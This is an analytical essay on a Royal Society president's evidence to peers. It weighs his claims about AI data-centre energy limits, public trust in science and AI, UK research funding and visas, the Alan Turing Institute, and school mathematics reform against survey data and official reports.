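Smith gave one piece of evidence that machines can do some of this work. About 20 years earlier, he said, he was involved in an experiment run alongside the national assessment of university research, now called the Research Excellence Framework. In physics and chemistry, a statistical analysis reproduced the panels' results in five minutes on a computer, rather than the 10 million person-hours he estimated. That is striking if he remembered it correctly, but matching the overall results for two subjects is much easier than judging a single unusual proposal. Academics would also tailor their writing to the formula once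 they knew what was in it.

### Will electricity bring AI to "a natural end"?

Smith told Lord Ranger that explainability mattered, but sustainability mattered more. Responding to worries about general AI and ever bigger computers, he said the expansion of data centres would "come to a natural end" because nobody could generate enough electricity or find enough cooling water to sustain it.

The expansion had not ended a year later. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an overview from the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts data centres' electricity use in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), up 17% in a year. Use by AI-focused centres rose by 50%. The agency projects 950 TWh for all data centres in 2030, about 3% of world demand, which implies growth of about 14% a year. In November 2026, Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* gave a newer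 IEA figure of roughly 1,000 TWh. Investors don't seem to expect the expansion to stop. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expected that spending to rise by another 75% in 2026.

Smith was right, though, that electricity is a serious constraint. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, calls power grids, not chips, the real bottleneck, and reports 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. At full capacity, they would use about 440 TWh a year, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. The UN's economic commission for Europe has warned that data centres in many regions are going up much faster than the grids needed to supply them (Global Issues, *AI datacentres pose growing threat to electricity systems worldwide*, 2026). The problem looks worse in Britain,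 where 140 proposed schemes could together need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand (IET, *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*), although developers will surely not build them all.

The IEA thinks bottlenecks have made the most aggressive forecasts for the next few years less likely. It lists a shortage of memory chips and the need to raise money from capital markets among the obstacles, but sees a chance of even faster growth after 2030 if companies overcome them. Some developers are already planning their own gas-fired power stations to avoid waiting for the grid. The overview has no figures for cooling water, so that half of the prediction is harder to check.

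Smith gave no date, so he is bound to be right eventually. If data centres' electricity use kept growing by 14% a year after 2030, by about 2056 it would equal the whole world's electricity use in 2030. That growth would have to slow before then. But a limit reached in the 2040s would do little to reassure anyone worried about what AI will be able to do in the 2030s.

AI can also become more capable when computing is limited. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If that rate continued and the electricity supply to AI were frozen today, in two years the same electricity would run 100 times as many tasks of the same kind, or the same number of tasks that are each 100 times as demanding. Companies have tended to choose more demanding tasks. The IEA says that reasoning and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps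 on its own, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. Gains this fast can't go on indefinitely, and they apply more to using models than to training new ones. A power shortage would probably slow progress, since developers have relied on more computing to train better models, but existing data centres would keep running and people could still find better ways to use them.

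### Trust, misinformation and critical thinking

Smith told the peers that science was under attack from misinformation, which blurs the line between what is true and what is open to debate. By "true" he meant "overwhelmingly probable or likely", as tomorrow's sunrise is. A Bayesian would define it this way, which leaves room for changing one's mind.

Smith saw a paradox in the Royal Society having to assert a kind of authority when the Enlightenment had overthrown the authority of books. He thought it should do so with some humility, because scientists can't just say, "Believe me; I am a scientist", but have to communicate and demonstrate. The ultimate solution, in his view, was a generation of children who leave school able to think critically and reject nonsense for themselves.

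Baroness Walmsley asked what scientists should do in the meantime. Smith didn't really know. The Society had traditionally dealt with science correspondents at the *Times*, the *Financial Times* and the BBC, but he said the people spreading falsehoods on social media didn't follow any of those. The Society was debating how to "influence the influencers", but he feared it might lose its own values in online fights. He doubted ministers should lead the effort, and insisted he was serious in suggesting that science needed somebody like Taylor Swift.

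The polling supports him on ministers. In a DSIT survey of 30,698 people, run from November 2025 to March 2026, 75% trusted university scientists at least a fair amount to give accurate information about science and technology, compared with 38% for ministers and MPs. He may have been too pessimistic about traditional media, since 59% wanted to hear about science and health from television or radio news and 36% from social media posts, although younger people leaned towards social media.

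People in Britain are much warier of AI than of scientists. The Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that 38% of adults thought AI had more risks than benefits, up from 25% in August 2024, while 13% thought the reverse. Misinformation was the most common concern, as Smith would have expected, with 81% saying AI could make it difficult to tell whether news or information is fake. Only 4% would trust AI with government decisions, but 25% would trust it with scientific research, one of the highest figures for any task. Horton (2025) reports in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* that 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly. If three-quarters of people trust scientists, a general distrust of experts probably isn't the main reason people distrust AI.

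Many people already seem to think critically about AI. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 74% of Britons don't trust AI's outputs enough to use them without checking, and that half use AI tools they don't fully trust.

Shah (2026), in *Why AI will fail without the humanities and social sciences*, instead puts the burden on the technology. Drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's distinction between trust and trustworthiness, he argues that it isn't enough to urge people to trust a new technology. The technology and the systems around it must deserve that trust, which requires good governance and clear liability. He cites Care.data, a scheme to link GP and hospital records that failed because its promoters thought it was obviously good and didn't engage the public. In *New report calls for decisive government action* (Margetts and Mökander, 2025), Helen Margetts makes the related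 point that people who trust public bodies to oversee AI tend to be more enthusiastic about it. This correlation doesn't prove that better regulators would make people more enthusiastic.

Smith's remedy and O'Neill's suit different problems. No regulator can vet every post about vaccines, so a reader's own judgement matters a great deal. But a patient facing a surgical program can't inspect it or run a trial, however well her school taught her to reason. At most, she can judge whether the people who approved it are competent and honest. Smith's question about a safety committee is therefore more relevant to trust in medical AI than his hopes for the classroom. Teaching critical thinking is also slow, since a child who started secondary school in the month Smith spoke will leave in about 2032. He offered no evidence that such lessons make people better at rejecting misinformation.

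### Where advice stops

Smith wanted the Society to keep its authority by staying out of politics. He told Lord Borwick that its duty was to give policymakers the best scientific advice, including what scientists think they understand and what is uncertain. In his view, science can describe the effects of global warming but can't determine what the policy on gas boilers should be. Elected politicians decide that, partly because the costs may fall on working-class households.

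When Lord Borwick suggested that deciding where the line falls is itself political, Smith answered, "The political decision of this president is to not be political." Lord Stern, an economist, objected that the questions of whether clean energy is cheaper than dirty energy, and how to make it so, deeply involve science and technology. Smith conceded that the line was fuzzy and that the Society's 1,800 Fellows disagreed about it, but said that many of the solutions were a matter for engineers. He didn't apply his rule of not being political to science policy, saying in the same session that the government should spend more on science than on nurses and calling the cost of British visas insane.

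The public might accept a slightly larger role for scientists. In the DSIT survey, 77% agreed that scientists should work with politicians to make sure that policy is based on scientific findings. This is still compatible with Smith's rule, because scientists can inform a decision without making it.

The rule is less restrictive for AI than it sounds. Politicians should decide whether to ban or license a powerful model, but how likely the model is to cause a disaster is a question about facts and uncertainties, which by Smith's own standard the Society should be trying to answer.

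## Research funding, computing power and mathematics teaching

Smith lobbied harder on research funding and school mathematics than on AI, and he thought Britain needed both to benefit from AI. When he became president of the Royal Society, ministers often called the country a science superpower, and he pointed out that its resources fell short of that ambition. Most of his figures cover science as a whole, so their implications for AI have to be inferred.

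### Research spending and visas

Smith said in *Anniversary Day Address 2024* that Britain ranked 11th in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for investment in research and development, behind Belgium, Austria and Finland. He added that China was raising its spending by 7% a year. He gave the same ranking to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in September 2025. In his farewell speech that December, *Anniversary Day Address 2025* (Smith, 2025), he put Britain in the middle of the G7 and level with the OECD average. Both descriptions can be true, because a few heavy spenders pull the average up, but the second is much less alarming.

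That ranking includes company spending. Paul Nurse, who later succeeded Smith, looked at the government's share separately in a 2023 review. He told MPs that the government funded R&D worth 0.46% of GDP, against an OECD average of 0.6%, which put Britain 27th of 36 countries (*Nurse, Grant and Tickell Reviews and Horizon Europe*, House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, 2023). Nurse also said that the Office for National Statistics had made mistakes in collecting the data, so I wouldn't rely on any country's exact rank.

 

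But if Smith wanted to show that ministers were spending too little, Nurse's figure was the stronger one.

Smith said that public spending on R&D rose from about £14 billion to £20 billion a year in the parliament that ended in 2024, and he wanted to return to that trajectory. He welcomed the government's later promise of £86 billion over four years, an average of £21.5 billion a year. If spending had instead grown from £20 billion at China's rate of 7% a year, the four-year total would have been about £95 billion. The promise therefore roughly maintains the budget but does not continue the earlier growth. Smith told the peers that science brings a far bigger return than other spending, but he gave no figure for that return, which the Treasury would surely want to see first.

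In the 2024 address, he gave his best-known number, saying that researchers coming to Britain faced upfront visa costs 17 times the average for other leading science nations. He also said that the Global Talent visa cost almost £6,000, which is correct. In 2024 an applicant paid a £716 fee plus a health surcharge of £1,035 a year, or £5,891 in total for five years. When he later spoke to the Lords, he said Britain was "17 times more expensive than any other country". This is a much stronger claim and presumably a slip, since some of those countries must charge more than their own average. In April 2023 he had told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that bringing a family to Britain cost six times as much as taking them to the Netherlands.

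He also told the MPs that the money was "almost irrelevant" compared with the tone of the immigration debate. If so, cutting the fees would achieve less than his later speeches suggest. His complaint about inconsistency is stronger. The government put up £54 million for fellowships to attract researchers from abroad, partly because many no longer wanted to work in the US. That sum would have covered the upfront costs of about 9,000 Global Talent visas.

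### What Britain can own, share or rent

Smith told the peers that frontier AI research needs "vast exascale computing and armies of PhD students". An exascale computer does a billion billion calculations a second. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six calculations for each parameter and each word fragment in the training text. GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, learned from about 300 billion fragments:

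6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ calculations

An exascale machine running at full speed could do that in under four days. By 2025 the largest training runs needed more than a thousand times as many calculations, which would take the same machine about ten years. AI chips save time by doing less precise arithmetic, but one exascale computer shared among the country's scientists still wouldn't put Britain at the frontier.

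AI researchers are also expensive to employ. At the 2023 hearing, the MP Stephen Metcalfe said that a researcher who might once have doubled their pay by moving to a company could now earn ten times as much. Nurse, whose institute housed a Google DeepMind lab, agreed that DeepMind paid far more than he could. Times Higher Education reported that DeepMind's budget was about £1 billion a year before it merged with Google's other AI team. The Alan Turing Institute spent little more than a quarter of that in its whole first decade.

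Smith wanted a national debate about technology, without concluding that Britain should try to match these companies. The debate would consider which technologies Britain could own and be great at, which it was good at but had to develop with others, and which it couldn't do at all and would have to "buy or rent". He said people in government had tried sorting technologies this way, but not systematically. He didn't say which group AI belonged in.

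This is not easy to do. Smith celebrated AI researchers' Nobel prizes in his 2024 address, but Hinton works in Canada, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper work for Google DeepMind. Britain has some of the talent, but an American company owns the laboratory. European research programmes fit the middle category better. According to Smith, British scientists won £635 million in grants in their first year back in Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund.

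Smith's test sorts technologies by how good Britain is at them and ignores how badly it would suffer if a supplier withdrew. Britain is weak in frontier language models, so by this test they look like something to rent. But Britain may be unable to do without them, and sorting by that risk would favour building its own. George Williamson, the Turing Institute's current chief executive, argues that Britain needs its own AI because a foreign supplier could cut off access, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*. The government's AI Council, on which Smith sat, had made a similar case in a draft memo, *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (AI Council, 2022). Its members warned of "handing the keys" to overseas companies.

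One compromise is to rent the best models for most purposes and keep a weaker one running on British computers as a fallback. This could be one that a foreign company has published for anyone to download, since nobody abroad could switch off Britain's copy. The AI Council objected that such models lagged behind the best. The gap matters a lot for defending networks against attack but hardly at all for summarising letters.

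Public computing is an example of the "stop-start investment" that Smith complained about. Conservative ministers chose Edinburgh for an exascale computer in 2023, Labour shelved the £800 million project in August 2024, and ten months later Labour committed up to £750 million to revive it. The government has since tried to run AI policy from the centre. *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair* (Saran, 2026) describes a taskforce that borrows from the country's Covid-19 taskforce, and *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (Civil Service World, 2026) places it in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet. The October 2026 Budget added £700 million for AI and gave critical data centres priority in connecting to the electricity grid, which is a real bottleneck (Chapman, 2026, *UK Budget 2026*). The £700 million is less than DeepMind used to spend in a year, so ministers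 still have to choose what the state should own.

### The Turing Institute and language models

Smith blamed part of the problem on UKRI, the body that distributes most government research money. He told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that it "never properly owned AI strategically". He said that while he ran the Turing Institute, he had an "umbilical cord" to one of UKRI's seven research councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, although AI mattered just as much in medicine and environmental science.

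He had said much the same to MPs in April 2023, while he still had the job. He told them AI was so important that "everybody's finger gets in the pie", and that an institute trying to serve the whole country had to hold many separate conversations. He also described a visit from Israeli academics who had £10 million for a joint AI programme if he could match it, but he had nowhere to look for the money.

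Ottoline Leyser, then UKRI's chief executive, replied that medicine and Antarctic research each needed their own AI expertise and that only UKRI could see across all of them. But she agreed that UKRI still needed to improve. She said that for some of its business it was still collecting nine numbers from its nine parts and adding them up, which she called "ridiculous". An organisation in that state would have struggled to own AI strategically, so her evidence mostly supports Smith.

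His critics blamed the institute itself. In June 2023 Tony Blair and William Hague published a report saying it had "demonstrably" failed to keep Britain at the cutting edge. They wanted to wind down its functions and fund a new national laboratory. Martin Goodson, then of the Royal Statistical Society, called it "at best irrelevant to the development of modern AI in the UK". *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), an essay posted on Alec Muffett's blog, quotes Goodson and says that the institute's output did not mention language models until early 2023, and that its new strategy that year referred to them once in 66 pages.

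Smith told Times Higher Education that the comments by Blair and Hague were "ill-informed" and that the two men hadn't consulted widely. He pointed to the institute's work with industry and the public sector, and asked for significant investment in AI research. On language models, he said his staff had briefed officials, run training and joined roundtables. Other senior researchers at the institute argued that the models had surprised the whole world.

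That last defence is weak. British national newspapers reported OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019. An institute on the Turing's budget couldn't have built GPT-3, and its link to EPSRC may well have made it slow to change direction, but it needed very little money to notice an important technology and tell ministers about it. In the institute's favour, the AI Council's memo of December 2022 mentions a Foundation Model programme at the Turing that had been consulting possible users and had identified a need for a large computing resource. So somebody there was working on foundation models by the time ChatGPT appeared, though that was more than two years after GPT-3. The memo is unsigned and doesn't show what part Smith played.

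The official review of the institute's first five years was less critical than Goodson was. Its panel found clear value and some internationally leading research, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance 'not fit for purpose'* (2024). But it found that some programmes duplicated work elsewhere, that financial oversight was too weak, and that governance by the founding universities was holding the institute back. It recommended proper core funding over several years. In *Ten Years of Turing* (Crowcroft, 2025), Jon Crowcroft, who was involved from the start, also lists the lack of assured long-term money among the institute's problems. This suggests that Smith inherited a bad structure, though he also ran the institute for five years.

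Since then the government has pushed the institute towards defence. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote in 2025 that defence and national security should be a core part of its work (UKTN, 2025). The institute agreed in August to "step up" that work (Times Higher Education, *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure*, 2025). Its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her departure five days before Smith's Lords session. Williamson replaced her in 2026, coming from a government centre that develops technology for national security.

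That April a further review found the institute's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* lists the panel's recommendations, which include a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. This is close to the opposite of what Smith wanted, a structure that reflected AI's uses in medicine, the environment and all other fields. The panel also wanted the institute to agree a value-for-money framework with EPSRC, which keeps the two bodies tied together. UKRI does now have a senior official with the title AI Senior Responsible Owner.

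The institute has also become more receptive to language models. In October 2026 it advertised for a *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling* (Alan Turing Institute), at a salary of £96,000 to £115,000.

### Mathematics for everyone

Smith has worked on mathematics teaching for much longer than on AI policy. In his 2004 review for ministers, he suggested teaching more statistics and data handling through other subjects, partly to free time for algebra and geometry in mathematics lessons. In 2017 he reviewed mathematics after 16, the age at which most pupils in England can drop it. He did not recommend that everyone continue to 18, because schools did not have enough teachers or a suitable range of courses.

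As president he was less patient. He said in 2024 that about half of adults were no better with numbers than a child leaving primary school, and in 2025 that around 150,000 A-level students a year leave school having studied little or no mathematics after 16. He wanted all pupils, including those on vocational courses, to study some mathematics and science until 18. He told the peers that the school curriculum was written "as if computers were never invented".

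Smith promoted a plan from the Royal Society's Mathematical Futures programme, which Martin Taylor chaired. The plan would combine mathematics, statistics and data science, make full use of computers, and extend into subjects "from PE to history and design". Smith also highlighted its proposals for stronger foundations in primary school, tests of how people use numbers in practice, and a large training programme for teachers.

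Here is an invented example of a lesson this would allow. A PE class times 20 pupils over 60 metres, ten of them after a warm-up. The warmed-up group is 0.3 seconds faster on average. To test whether luck could explain the gap, the pupils write a short program that randomly splits the 20 results into two groups of ten and records the difference between their averages. They run it 1,000 times. Suppose the first group is at least 0.3 seconds faster in 180 of the runs. Luck alone would then produce such a gap about 18% of the time, so the class has only weak evidence that warming up helps. A good teacher would also ask how the groups were chosen, because if the keenest runners volunteered to warm up, they might have been faster anyway, and the program can't correct for that.

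No pupil could do this by hand in an hour, and it needs very little algebra. A language model could write the program in seconds, which weakens Smith's argument that such skills lead to well-paid jobs. Pupils still benefit from knowing to ask about the volunteers.

Smith didn't think Britain would ever train enough mathematics teachers, because graduates can earn more elsewhere. He proposed using teachers of other subjects as "teachers of maths". Biology and psychology graduates, for example, have usually studied some statistics and could teach it within their own subjects. He admitted that he had no similar solution for physics. The plan is sensible, but it carries the risk he complained about at UKRI. Unless someone in each school is in charge of data skills, several teachers across biology, geography and PE may explain averages while none gets as far as uncertainty.

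Universities are another obstacle. Lord Lucas said universities tell schools to keep doing what they are doing, and Smith agreed. He described A-levels as basically a university entrance exam and wanted to change the incentives that let universities shape the whole system.

### The curriculum review

The Labour government announced a Curriculum and Assessment Review in 2024. That November, Smith said its call for evidence lacked ambition. In September 2025 he called the review "timid, half-hearted and not ambitious enough". The final report came out two months later, so he can only have been judging the interim findings and the general direction. In the 2025 address he said that the final report was "not at all ambitious" and that the government had lost an opportunity.

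The government's response in November 2025 included some of what Smith wanted. Ministers promised to replace the computer science GCSE, an exam for 16-year-olds, with a broader one in computing, and to explore a new qualification in data science and AI for students aged 16 to 18. They also planned a stepping-stone course for some of the students who have to retake GCSE mathematics. Smith had called the policy of compulsory retakes a "monstrous, scandalous waste of effort".

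The verdict is fair by Smith's own standard, because an optional qualification will attract students who already like data and do little for the 150,000 who stop mathematics at 16. But the reviewers faced the same teacher shortage that had made Smith cautious in 2017, and he has not shown that schools could now find enough teachers for everyone to study mathematics to 18.

In 2024 he asked for a curriculum combining mathematics with "data, computing and AI". In his farewell address he made nearly the same case, for mathematics, statistics and data science supported by digital technologies, but did not mention AI. He may simply have run short of time, since much of the speech was about attacks on science in the US and he had discussed AI with the peers less than three months earlier.
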